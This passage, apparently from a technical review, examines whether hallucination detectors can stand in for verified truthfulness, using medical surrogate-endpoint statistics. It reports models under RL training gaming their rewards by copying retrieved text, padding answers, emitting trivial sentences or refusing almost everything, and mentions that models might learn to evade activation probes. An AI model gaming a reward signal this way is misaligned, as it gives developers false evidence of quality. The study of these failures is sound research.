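The usual validation would not have revealed the problem. For the old version, 67% of flagged claims are false, compared with 5% of unflagged ones. For the new version, the figures are 85% and 15%. The detector is useful for finding errors in both versions, and it is right about 88% of the old version's claims and 85% of the new version's. But whether or not a claim is flagged, it is more likely to be false if it comes from the new version, which violates Prentice's criterion.

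A larger test would also fail to show that false claims have become more common. It would only estimate the fall in flagged claims more precisely. With 1,000 claims from each version, a standard 95% confidence interval would put that fall between about 5.8 and 12.7 points, treating the claims as independent. With 100,000 claims, the interval would narrow to between 8.9 and 9.6 points.

In close comparisons, more data can make a wrong result nearly certain. Schultzberg considers a true gain of 1.6 points from a 60% baseline, with the same 3-point drop in sensitivity as before. With 1,000 tasks per arm, the judge's scores show a loss 58% of the time. With 100,000 tasks per arm, the same calculation gives about 99%.

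### Error rates in real comparisons

The error rates in the running example are hypothetical, but Crayton found that a real scorer's error rate varied widely with the kind of prompt. Crayton asked six models 180 questions about invented cities, films and scientists, using six kinds of prompt. An automated scorer judged whether each response made an unsupported claim about the invented subject. On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer had an F1 score of 0.916, which most evaluators would consider very good. But the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% for one kind of prompt to 33.3% for another.

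Those two rates come from only 38 and 21 acceptable responses, and the differences between prompts could be due to chance. Crayton provides stronger evidence from a larger test, which used 300 matched pairs of responses to compare a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge with a neutral request to reconsider. The confident prompt increased unsupported claims by 9.3 points when measured by the scorer, but by only 2.3 points when measured by a separate language model used as the reference. The smaller increase could have been zero. The scorer exaggerated the effect by 7.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 12.8).

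In two other comparisons, the scorer got the direction right. The experiment shows that the scorer's disagreement with the reference model depended on the prompt. Because no human checked the labels, it does not show which of the two was closer to the truth.

Crayton also describes how error rates can change without any part of the scorer becoming less accurate. The scorer used fixed rules for clear responses and passed ambiguous ones to a language model. If a new prompt makes more responses ambiguous, the language model scores a larger share of all responses, and the average error rate changes unless the model and the rules are equally accurate.

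*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found similar problems when comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on test questions with known answers. On biology questions, Mistral Large as the judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, with a λ (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of 0.09, and moderately useful on Qwen's, with a λ of 0.38. On mathematics questions, the two λ values were closer and the models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but the judge's raw verdicts showed a 4.6-point gap in the opposite direction.

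A common remedy is to estimate the true share of correct answers from the judge's known error rates:

(accepted share + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This correction works if the error rates are right for the model being scored. But to save on labelling, evaluators may measure the rates on one model and use them for both. In the running example, applying the old version's rates to the new version gives (0.8525 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70, or 93%, when the true figure is 75%. The correction would turn an apparent gain of 9 points into one of 13, although truthfulness had fallen by 5.

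Fiedler observed this kind of failure in the biology test, where a correction based on shared error rates favoured the wrong model with high confidence. The risk is greatest with weak judges, because the correction divides by λ, which is small for them. At a λ of 0.09, a one-point mismatch in the percentage of answers accepted becomes an error of about 11 points in the estimated accuracy.

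## What happens when models are trained to score well

In the running example, the retrained model made different mistakes from the old one, and the detector missed more of them. This outcome would have been more likely if the developer had used the detector's score as the reward in training, because training would have favoured the false claims that the detector tends to accept.

### Why training strains a surrogate

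Most of the experiments below use a training method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a grader scores them. GRPO then adjusts the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely, regardless of why an answer scored well.

Suppose the old version writes 99% of its claims in a plain style and 1% in a style that names people and sources more fully. In the plain style, 80% of claims are true and the detector accepts 76%. In the fuller style, 75% are true and it accepts 85%. A developer who tests the detector on the old version will hardly notice the fuller style, because the overall sensitivity and specificity still round to 90% and 80%. But answers in the fuller style usually score above average, so each round of training makes them more common. If the fuller style replaces the plain one completely, the flagged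 share falls from 24% to about 15%, and the share of true claims falls from 80% to 75%.

Training a model to raise a detector's score is much more likely to exploit a weakness in the measure than using a marker to choose a drug. A drug company may use the marker to choose among a few compounds, whereas training makes hundreds or thousands of small changes to the model, all in the direction that raises the score.

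Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. The law is often shortened to say that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this effect in reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimized a language model against a small reward model, the score from the small reward model kept rising, but the score from the large one rose and then fell.

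Closing one loophole can also lead a model to another. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write hallucinations that were hard to detect, which they used to train a detector. The model received a high reward when the detector rarely flagged an answer, so it could score well by writing accurate answers instead of hallucinations. The team then withheld the reward unless an answer left out the correct response or introduced a name missing from the sources. The model turned to trivial answers and refusals, so the team added a penalty for those.

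### Copying from the sources

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied models that answer questions using passages retrieved by search. Their reward, R, was the share of an answer's sentences that a small checking model judged to be supported by the passages. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on about 3,700 questions and tested it on ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers.

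R rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the answers got worse. Their average length fell from 74 words to 14, and the share of words copied from the passages in runs of at least five rose from 38.8% to 72.8%. By the end, 81% of answers contained no sentence of the model's own. Exact match, the share of known correct answers that appear in the text, fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

Copying raises R because the checker accepts copied sentences more often than others. Pham and colleagues call a sentence copied if at least half its words lie in such runs, and authored otherwise. Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which a share ρ are copied. Let s_c be the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts and s_a the share of authored ones. The checker then accepts nρs_c copied sentences and n(1 − ρ)s_a authored ones. Dividing the total by n gives

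R = ρs_c + (1 − ρ)s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

When s_c is larger than s_a, more copying raises R even if the model's own sentences become no more reliable. In sample answers from the untrained model, the checker accepted 95.8% of copied sentences and 84.7% of authored ones. At those rates, an answer with 30% copied sentences has an expected R of 88.0%, and one with 80% copied sentences has an expected R of 93.6%.

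The checker was mostly right to accept the copied sentences. In a separate collection of answers with human labels, 1.9% of copied sentences contained errors, compared with 12.2% of authored ones. So this failure, unlike the reversal in the running example, does not depend on a change in the detector's error rates. It arises because an answer can be supported by the passages without being useful. A second checker, which the team had not used in training, would not have exposed the problem. It accepted 82.5% of authored sentences before training and 96.1% of the few that remained afterwards.

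Llama 3.1 8B learned a simpler shortcut. After training, its most frequent sentences included "A film was made." and "A song was released." If the question is about a song, a sentence like the second is almost certain to pass. R reached 99.8%, while exact match fell from 35.2% to 0.5%.

Pham and colleagues then tried some standard remedies on Qwen3.5-9B. A KL penalty lowers the reward as the model's word probabilities move away from those of the original model. A copy penalty lowers it in proportion to the share of copied words. DPO, an alternative to GRPO, trains the model on pairs of existing answers to favour the one with the higher R. The "empty" column in the table gives the share of supported authored sentences that the checker accepts on the basis of the question alone.

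| Training | R | Copied words | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

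The KL penalty stopped the increase in copying, but the model refused more than twice as many questions as before. With the copy penalty, the model copied much less and refused almost two thirds of the questions. Even when the two answers in each DPO pair contained about the same amount of copying, copying rose to 44.9%. Every version had a higher R and a lower exact match than the untrained model.

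Pham and colleagues compared only one strength of KL penalty, 0.04, with no penalty. They argue from theory that no other strength would remove the shortcuts. With a penalty of strength β, ideal training would give each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward. Answers with a higher R therefore gain probability relative to others at any β, and a stronger penalty reduces the improvement along with the shortcuts. The argument is good, but it does not show how useful the best compromise might be.

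Their own remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes GRPO in two ways. First, a sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it itself, the question alone does not support it, and the passages do. The credit for a sentence that passes all three tests is

1 − ln p / ln 0.5

where p is the checker's probability that the passages support it. The credit is 0 at a probability of 0.5, about 0.58 at 0.75, and 1 at certainty.

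Second, ASC evaluates each sentence separately. Ordinary GRPO makes every sentence in a high-scoring answer more likely, including copied or empty ones. In the team's samples, it would have raised the probability of 72.0% of the copied sentences it affected and 75.5% of the authored ones with real support, so it hardly distinguished between them. ASC compares each sentence's credit with the average for all sentences in the group of eight answers, so a sentence without credit can never be above average.

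The team tested ASC on four models and five question sets, three of which were not used in training. Gemma 4 31B, a language model from a different family than the checker, judged the authored sentences. The error rate of these sentences fell in all 20 combinations of model and question set, by a median of 38%. Supported authored sentences per answer rose by a median of 46%, as measured by a separate checker. Copying, empty sentences and refusals also fell in every combination.

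Two people then labelled sentences without knowing which model had written them. For 250 questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, they found 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the ASC model's. Gemma's rates for the same model and question set were 27.9% and 17.4%. The human labels therefore confirm that the rate fell, but suggest that it fell by about a quarter instead of more than a third.

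Training with the KL penalty produced a higher average R than ASC (92.7% versus 90.6%), so a developer who chose by R would have picked the KL version. Yet two language-model judges preferred ASC's answers to that version's in about 56% of comparisons, counting ties as half. They rated ASC about equal to the untrained model, so its more reliable sentences did not make the answers clearly better as a whole. Another weakness of ASC is that it gives no credit for refusing. On questions where the original model had rightly refused because the passages lacked an answer, ASC usually answered anyway, and the judge mostly preferred the refusal.

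### Padding with true but irrelevant claims

When no source text limits a model's answer, the model can raise its score with facts that have little to do with the question. Chen and colleagues tested this by switching parts of their FactGRPO reward on and off. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on example answers to about 3,000 questions, then used GRPO on about 4,000 more. They tested each version on six sets of open-ended questions, using VeriScore to measure precision and GPT-4o to compare each answer's helpfulness with that of the untrained model's answer. A win rate below 50% means that GPT-4o picked the untrained model's answer more often.

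| Parts of the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
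| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding only precision raised it by 24.7 points but made the answers less helpful. Adding a reward for detail improved both factuality measures further but made the answers much less helpful. This version had the highest precision in the table and 63% more supported claims than the untrained model, but won only 36.9% of comparisons. Chen and colleagues found that it had added general statements that were true but not very relevant.

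Adding the relevance part, a small bonus from a language-model judge, to the precision part lowered precision by only 1.6 points and raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%. This version is the team's main result, and its precision is 23.1 points higher than the untrained model's. The version with all three parts and a low weight on detail gained 22.1 points and was slightly more helpful than the untrained model, but a higher weight on detail brought the padding back.

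DPO raised precision by 22.8 points, nearly as much as the main result, but its win rate was only 37.8%. A developer who looked only at precision would have seen almost no difference between the two.

The helpfulness results are fairly credible because the judge in training was a much weaker model than GPT-4o, so the trained model had not simply learned GPT-4o's preferences. But Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers because they considered it too expensive, so VeriScore is the only evidence for the gain in precision.

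Amatya and colleagues give examples of padding from their own, much shorter FactGRPO training run. When they asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the precision part of the reward. This run left out the relevance part, but that part adds at most 0.1.

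After a second run with the full reward, 36% of the model's biographies still contained supported but irrelevant claims. That share was no higher than for the other long-answer models tested, where it ranged up to about 46%. These figures show that a model can pad its answers and still get a high reward, but not that the training caused the padding.

Ryu and colleagues saw the opposite problem when they trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical questions and rewarded only coverage of the desired points. Coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but precision, the share of sentences that were both correct and necessary, fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. The answers became almost four times as long, and GPT-5.4 preferred them to the untrained model's in only 3.1% of comparisons. Rewarding the harmonic mean of coverage and precision gave 32.5% coverage, 53.2% precision and a win rate of 68.0%.

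The result depends on how the reward combines the two goals. In another version, Ryu and colleagues kept the coverage reward and added "necessary" and "factually correct" to its list of requirements. The win rate was only 4.3%. With this reward, a model can fail both requirements and make up the loss by covering more of the other points. That is harder with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low.

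### Refusals and one-word answers

Rewards for short questions can fail differently, because a model can raise its average score by answering fewer of them. KnowRL's reward includes 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model has probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1. This exceeds the 1 point for declining only when p is more than two thirds. A small model is rarely that likely to be right about obscure facts.

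Amatya and colleagues trained KnowRL models five times. In four runs, the refusal rate reached 97% to 100% by the final fifth of training. In the other run, it stayed near 0.2%. That run began with supervised training on example answers and used a learning rate a tenth of that in KnowRL's released code, so each update changed the model less. Neither change kept refusals low on its own. But the run with few refusals ended with a lower reward than the KnowRL paper reported.

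Amatya and colleagues compared KnowRL with the other four methods by training Llama 3.1 8B with each of the five and giving the resulting models the same tests. The short questions came from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA. The long answers included 490 biographies, and the last two columns show averages for these.

| Method | SimpleQA correct | SimpleQA declined | TruthfulQA correct | Claims per biography | Precision |
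|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0% | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% |

FAITH had the highest precision for biographies because its biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. Its advantage in precision was statistically significant after a filter removed irrelevant claims. The supervised stage, which used short reference answers as examples, seems to have caused the short length. The biographies were already three words long at the end of that stage, and the reinforcement learning that followed did not make them longer.

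FactGRPO's result on SimpleQA also looks better than it is. Correct answers rose from 34 to 52 out of 1,000, but wrong answers rose from 154 to 534 because the model declined far fewer questions. Again, almost all of this change came from the supervised stage, after which the model declined 41.6% of questions.

The only other significant gain was small. With irrelevant claims removed, FactGRPO's combined VeriScore result for biographies was 0.342, compared with 0.325 for the untrained model. The difference was no longer significant after a reasonable change to the number of claims needed for full recall.

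Amatya and colleagues also scored the different models' answers with each method's reward. If the rewards all measured factuality well, they should roughly agree about which answers were best, but they did not. FLAME's reward was higher for the untrained model's answers than for those of the model trained with FLAME.

This study is a weak test of whether the methods can work at full scale. For FactGRPO, the team ran 400 of about 3,700 training steps and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward hardly rose during those steps. Before testing the model, the team predicted a gain far below the published one. In their original-setup test, precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with the 21.2 points Chen and colleagues had reported. With so little training, the small gain is only weak evidence against the published result.

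The team trained each method only once on the common model, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs. Their human audit also showed that VeriScore is strict, which could hide some gains. Some of the original results did hold up, such as FactAlign's, whose released model scored 2.7 points higher than its starting model on a combined measure of precision and recall. The evidence is stronger against assuming that a published gain will carry over to another model with modest training. There is also direct evidence that FAITH did harm, because its model could no longer write a biography.

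### Probes on a frozen model

If a detector reads the activations of the model being trained, the model might also learn to produce false claims with activations that look safe. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a frozen copy of the original model read the trained model's text. The probes that supply the reward use the copy's activations, so the trained model can influence its reward only through what it writes.

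In their system, one probe finds factual claims as the model writes, and another estimates the probability that each is false. When that probability is above 0.7, the model reviews the claim and keeps, retracts or corrects it. During training, separate probes grade the retractions and corrections. The reward multiplies the relevant probe's score by ratings for legibility and staying on topic, so a correction needs to score well on all of them.

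The full system's 58% reduction in hallucinations has three parts:

- 10 points come from the trained model hallucinating less in its ordinary writing.
- 35 points come from inserting the corrections into the answer, after which the model makes fewer errors in the text that follows.
- 13 points come from the corrections resolving errors that the model has already made.

The 58% reduction also depends on generating 32 candidate corrections each time and using the probes to choose among them. The untrained model achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections. So roughly half of the 58% reduction required no training, and a developer who released the trained model by itself would get only the 10-point improvement.

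Training alone left the number of claims per answer almost unchanged, but with inserted corrections it fell about 7%, from 63.6 to 59.1. That drop is too small to explain most of the reduction, though it may have contributed. The monitoring probes detected 56% of the hallucinations. Of those, the system corrected 22%, properly retracted 36%, and mishandled the other 42%.

The 10-point part is in one way better evidence than the scores in the other experiments, because it was a side effect of training that rewarded good corrections, not a low rate of hallucination in ordinary answers. But like the rest of the 58%, it depends on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers. The team's manual checks do not give a separate estimate.

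Prasad and colleagues found that the probes chose equally good corrections whether they used activations from the frozen copy or the trained model, which suggests that training had not disrupted the signals the probes rely on. They do not report a comparison with a model trained against probes on its own changing activations, so the benefit of freezing remains unproven. They also say that more optimization might eventually teach the model to evade the probes.

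### What distinguished the better results

Rewarding several outcomes together is the best-tested difference. Chen and colleagues added relevance to a precision reward, and Ryu and colleagues added coverage to one, each keeping the rest of the training the same. In experiments with Qwen3.5-9B, Pham and colleagues removed parts of ASC one at a time. Without the test for copying, the share of copied words rose from 22.2% to 33.3%. Without the test for empty sentences, the error rate on one set of expert questions rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

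Adding more terms to a reward is not enough, though, since the copy penalty and the high weight on detail both made the answers worse in other ways. ASC and the reward that Prasad and colleagues used both multiply their parts, so a high score on one cannot make up for a zero on another. Ryu and colleagues compared their harmonic mean with a simple average, which gave slightly higher precision (55.3% instead of 53.2%) but much lower coverage (26.2% instead of 32.5%). This supports the harmonic mean for that task, but none of the teams tested multiplication against addition for a detector score.

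A held-out evaluator, one not used in training, gives a fairer measurement of the model but doesn't improve it, and it measures only the property it assesses. The second checker in the copying experiment missed the problem because, like the first, it measured support. Measures of other properties (exact match, answer length, refusals and helpfulness) exposed the shortcuts. Human labels, which Pham and colleagues used for ASC, also protect against errors that two automated graders share.

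Freezing the detector is only a suggestion so far. It stops a model from earning a false reward through changes to its activations, but not through changes to its text. The support checker and VeriScore also stayed fixed during training, and models still learned to raise both scores without giving better answers.

The evidence on limiting optimization is mixed. The lower learning rate helped prevent KnowRL's refusals only when combined with the supervised stage. With the KL penalty, the model refused to answer instead of copying. Stopping early might not have helped either, because answers in the copying experiment became much shorter within the first quarter of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton could see where further training became harmful because they had a stand-in for human judgment at every stage. The progress curves in these experiments come from automated measures, so they do not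 show whether or when careful verification would have found a drop in truthfulness.

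## Statistical conditions for trusting one comparison of two models

Without careful verification after training, a developer can only infer truthfulness from the detector's score, and that inference requires assumptions about the detector. Since 1989, medical statisticians have proposed several sets of conditions under which an effect on a surrogate implies an effect on the true outcome. Some of these sets are too strict for a hallucination detector because they require the surrogate to lie on the causal path to the outcome.

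### Prentice's definition and conditions

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined a surrogate as a measure for which a test of whether two treatments have the same effect on it is also a valid test of whether they have the same effect on the true outcome. For a detector to meet this definition, two equally truthful models should get the same score apart from chance, and any difference in truthfulness should appear as a difference in score.

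Let Z be the version of the model, S the detector's verdict on a claim (1 if it accepts the claim, 0 if it flags it), and Y the verified truth (1 if true, 0 if false). Researchers usually check four conditions:

1. P(Y | Z) ≠ P(Y). The versions differ in truthfulness. In the running example, 80% of the old version's claims are true and 75% of the new version's.
2. P(S | Z) ≠ P(S). The versions differ in score. The detector flags 24.0% of claims from one and 14.8% from the other.
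3. P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y). The verdict carries information about truth. With both versions pooled, 90% of unflagged claims are true and 26% of flagged ones.
4. P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S). Claims with the same verdict are equally likely to be true, whichever version wrote them.

Prentice's own criteria were essentially the last two. Later papers, such as *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events in trials*, list all four. Under the first criterion, if retraining changes neither truthfulness nor the score, the comparison can't count as evidence for the detector, even though the score correctly showed no change.

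The running example meets the first three conditions but not the fourth. The share of unflagged claims that are true falls from 94.7% for the old version to 85.3% for the new one, and the share of flagged claims that are true falls from 33.3% to 15.3%.

The fourth condition matters because it allows the developer to convert a change in the score into a change in truthfulness. If it held, the true effect would be

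[P(Y = 1 | S = 1) − P(Y = 1 | S = 0)] × change in the share accepted

With the old version's figures, the bracket is 94.7 − 33.3, or 61.4 percentage points. The accepted share rose by 9.25 points, so the share of true claims should have risen by 5.7 points, but it fell by 5. The 10.7-point discrepancy is entirely due to the new version's claims being less often true than the old version's claims with the same verdict.

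Prentice's discussion of breast cancer screening shows why the condition is hard to meet. Researchers wanted to use a diagnosis of advanced cancer in place of death from breast cancer. The definition of "advanced" had to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis had almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that women with the diagnosis faced the same risk whether or not they had been screened. Setting a detector's threshold involves a similar conflict. A strict detector misses few false claims from either version of the model, but it also flags some true ones, and retraining can change the proportion of flagged claims that are false.

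The fourth condition does not fully justify the developer's inference, even when it holds. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* shows that under this condition a real effect on the outcome implies an effect on the surrogate, but not the reverse. With a simple flag, adding the third condition guarantees the reverse too, as the formula above shows. But changes at different levels of a graded score can offset each other, so the surrogate can change while the outcome does not.

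Suppose a detector gives each claim a suspicion score of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and claims with equal scores are equally reliable in both versions of a model: 95%, 90% and 30% are true at the three levels. The old version's claims divide 20%, 70% and 10% among the levels, and the new version's divide 60%, 10% and 30%. Average suspicion falls from 0.46 to 0.38, but the share of true claims also falls, from 85% to 75%. This happens because the share of true claims drops by 60 percentage points between scores of 0.5 and 0.9, but by only 5 points between 0.1 and 0.5. Prentice excluded exact cancellation with an extra assumption, which he thought would usually be harmless but would need justification.

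### A fair but imprecise detector also fails

Suppose instead that retraining raises the share of true claims from 80% to 90%, and that the detector still accepts 90% of true claims and flags 80% of false ones. The share of claims it accepts then rises by 7 points, from 76% to 83%, so the detector only rescales the true 10-point gain.

Yet this detector fails Prentice's fourth condition. 97.6% of the new version's unflagged claims are true, up from 94.7%, and 52.9% of its flagged claims are true, up from 33.3%. When a model makes fewer false claims, a larger share of both its flagged and unflagged claims are true. If the detector's error rates stay constant while truthfulness changes, only a perfect detector meets the condition.

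Prentice's condition suits a marker through which a drug has its whole effect on the outcome. A detector only measures the outcome, with errors, and it can measure two versions fairly without explaining why they differ. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's standard "very high, and probably unrealistic" even for medicine. When a detector fails the condition, the direction of the failure is more informative than the fact that it failed. In this example, claims that receive the same verdict are more reliable when they come from the new version, so the score understates the gain. In the running example, they are less reliable, and the score hides a loss.

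### Testing for equal reliability

To test the fourth condition, Prentice proposed a regression that estimates the effect of treatment separately at each value of the surrogate. The equivalent for claims, with people verifying a sample from both versions, is a logistic regression:

log odds that a claim is true = a + bS + cZ + dSZ

The coefficient c is the difference between versions among flagged claims, and c + d is the difference among unflagged claims. If the condition holds, c and d are both zero. In the running example, c is −1.02 and d is −0.11, so the new version's odds of being right are about a third of the old version's, whether or not the detector flagged the claim. Claims from the same answer often share errors, so standard errors should be clustered by prompt.

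Researchers often misread this test as requiring only a statistically insignificant result. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, states the condition as a treatment effect that "becomes statistically insignificant" after adjustment for the surrogate. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* compared the treatments in a throat cancer trial separately among patients whose treatment had failed early and those whose treatment had not. Five-year survival did not differ significantly between treatments in either group (all P values were above 0.10), and the paper concluded that the condition was satisfied.

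A difference can also be statistically insignificant because the sample is small. If the developer checked 50 unflagged claims from each version in the running example, the 9.4-point difference would typically have a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 21 points. The difference would not reach significance almost two times in three. If an insignificant difference counted as validation, the developer could validate almost any detector by checking few enough claims.

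An equivalence test requires evidence that the difference is small. The developer chooses a margin, such as 2 percentage points, and then concludes that the versions are equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies within that margin. The chance of declaring equivalence is then at most 5% when the real difference is at least as large as the margin. If reliability differs by no more than 2 points among both flagged and unflagged claims, the effect the developer predicts from the old version's figures is wrong by no more than 2 points.

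If 94.7% of unflagged claims were true in both versions, the developer would need to verify about 2,100 from each for an 80% chance of passing. At the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid, verifying them would cost about $32,000. The developer would need about 9,500 flagged claims from each version, because a proportion near one third varies more from sample to sample than one near 94.7%. Widening the margin for flagged claims to 10 points would reduce that number to about 380. The prediction could then be wrong by at most 3.2 points, because only 14.8% of the new version's claims are flagged.

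With that many labels, the developer could also compare the truthfulness of the two versions directly. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) note in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* that medical researchers likewise don't need the surrogate to estimate the effect if a new trial measures the outcome. The test is therefore useful mainly if its result also applies to later comparisons. Prentice thought that evidence about one pair of treatments might support using a surrogate for closely related ones, but he was "somewhat pessimistic". He cited a large prevention trial that changed patients' blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. Schultzberg proved that passing the test in every past comparison still wouldn't guarantee that effects on the score predict effects on truth across comparisons.

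### The proportion of the effect explained

A pass-or-fail condition gives no credit to a surrogate that captures most of an effect. In 1992, Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed measuring how much it captures. They fit one regression of the outcome on treatment alone and a second that also includes the surrogate. If c is the treatment coefficient in the first and c* is the coefficient in the second, the proportion explained is

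1 − c*/c

The proportion is 1 if adjusting for the surrogate removes the whole treatment effect, so that c* is 0, and it is 0 if the adjustment leaves the effect unchanged.

The proportion explained can fall below 0 or above 1, so it isn't really a proportion. In the running example, the difference between versions on the log-odds scale is −0.29 before adjustment for the verdict (c) and about −1.09 after it, which gives a proportion explained of about −2.8. The value exceeds 1 if the new version is more truthful overall but its claims are less reliable than the old version's claims with the same verdict.

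Detectors raise a more basic problem. In the earlier example of the fair detector, the share of true claims rises from 80% to 90%, so the odds that a claim is true rise from 4 to 9, a factor of 2.25. For either version, acceptance by the detector multiplies the odds by 4.5, and a flag divides them by 8. The new version's odds are therefore still 2.25 times the old version's, both among accepted claims and among flagged claims. Adjusting for the detector's verdict leaves the difference between versions unchanged, so the proportion explained is exactly 0.

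The result would be the same for a detector that was right 99% of the time, as long as its error rates stayed constant. In percentage points instead of log odds, the detector in the example explains 4.3 points of the 10-point gain, or 43%. Because the measure gives 0% or 43% for the same data depending on the scale, it is a poor basis for deciding whether to trust a detector that tracks the gain perfectly.

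The estimate of the proportion explained is also very imprecise unless the treatment has a large effect, because c is in the denominator. Suppose the share of true claims rises from 80% to 85%, and people verify 1,000 claims from each version. The 95% confidence interval for c runs from 0.12 to 0.58, so dividing the same number by each end gives results that differ about fivefold. With 200 claims from each version, the interval for c includes zero, and the interval for the proportion explained can be unbounded.

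### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Another weakness of Prentice's fourth condition is that it compares groups formed after treatment began. Patients who reach a given marker level on a drug may differ in other ways from patients who reach it on a placebo. Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, explain that comparing patients at equal marker levels therefore mixes the treatment's effect with differences between the patients.

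Unflagged claims can become less reliable overall when a larger share of them comes from hard questions. Suppose that 98% of unflagged claims on easy questions and 80% of those on hard questions are true, both before and after retraining. Hard questions supply 10% of the unflagged claims before retraining and 40% after, because the retrained model writes more about them. The share of all unflagged claims that are true then falls from 96.2% to 90.8%, although it stays the same within each type of question. The developer could correct for this by estimating truthfulness from detector scores separately for easy and hard questions.

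In 2002, Frangakis and Rubin proposed a different kind of grouping, which classifies each patient by the marker levels they would have with and without the treatment. Treatment can't move a patient between these groups, called principal strata, so comparing outcomes within a group gives a causal effect. A marker is a principal surrogate if treatment has no average effect on the outcome in groups where it has no effect on the marker. Gilbert and Hudgens call this property causal necessity. They add causal sufficiency, which requires that a large enough effect on the marker always comes with an effect on the outcome.

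They also propose estimating the causal effect predictiveness surface, which gives the effect on the outcome for every pair of marker levels. For a good surrogate, this effect is near zero when the two levels are equal and further from zero as the difference between them grows.

In medicine, researchers can't observe a patient's surrogate level under both treatment and placebo, because each patient is in only one arm. Gilbert and Hudgens predict the missing level from a measurement taken before treatment. Their method works best for HIV vaccines, because people who receive a placebo have almost no HIV-specific immune response, so their level is known in advance. The method also assumes that once the response to the vaccine is known, the earlier measurement doesn't help predict the risk of infection.

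A developer can give the same prompt to both versions. If each version always gives the same answer to a given prompt, the developer can observe both verdicts and verify both answers. Suppose that 1,000 questions produce these results:

| Old verdict to new verdict | Questions | Average change in truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 830 | −7 points |
| Flagged to accepted | 130 | +10 points |
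| Accepted to flagged | 40 | −12 points |

The flagged share falls by 9 points, but truthfulness also falls by about 5. Answers do improve on the questions where the detector stops flagging them. Most of the loss in truthfulness occurs on questions where the detector's verdict did not change, which violates causal necessity. The table shows where the surrogate fails much more clearly than the pooled regression does.

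Summary measures can hide it again. Gilbert and Hudgens suggest taking the size of the average effect where the marker improved and dividing it by the sum of that size and the size of the average effect where the marker did not change. They interpret a result above 0.5 as a sign that the marker has some surrogate value. Here the result is 10/(10 + 7), or 0.59, because the measure ignores how many questions are in each group. They also recommend examining the whole surface.

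Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so each version can give many different answers to the same prompt. By sampling repeatedly and verifying the answers, the developer can estimate how often each version's answers to a prompt are true, how often the detector flags them, and how the detector's verdicts relate to truth within each version. These quantities identify the average effect of retraining on both score and truth for each prompt, whereas no medical trial can identify the equivalent effects of a treatment for an individual patient.

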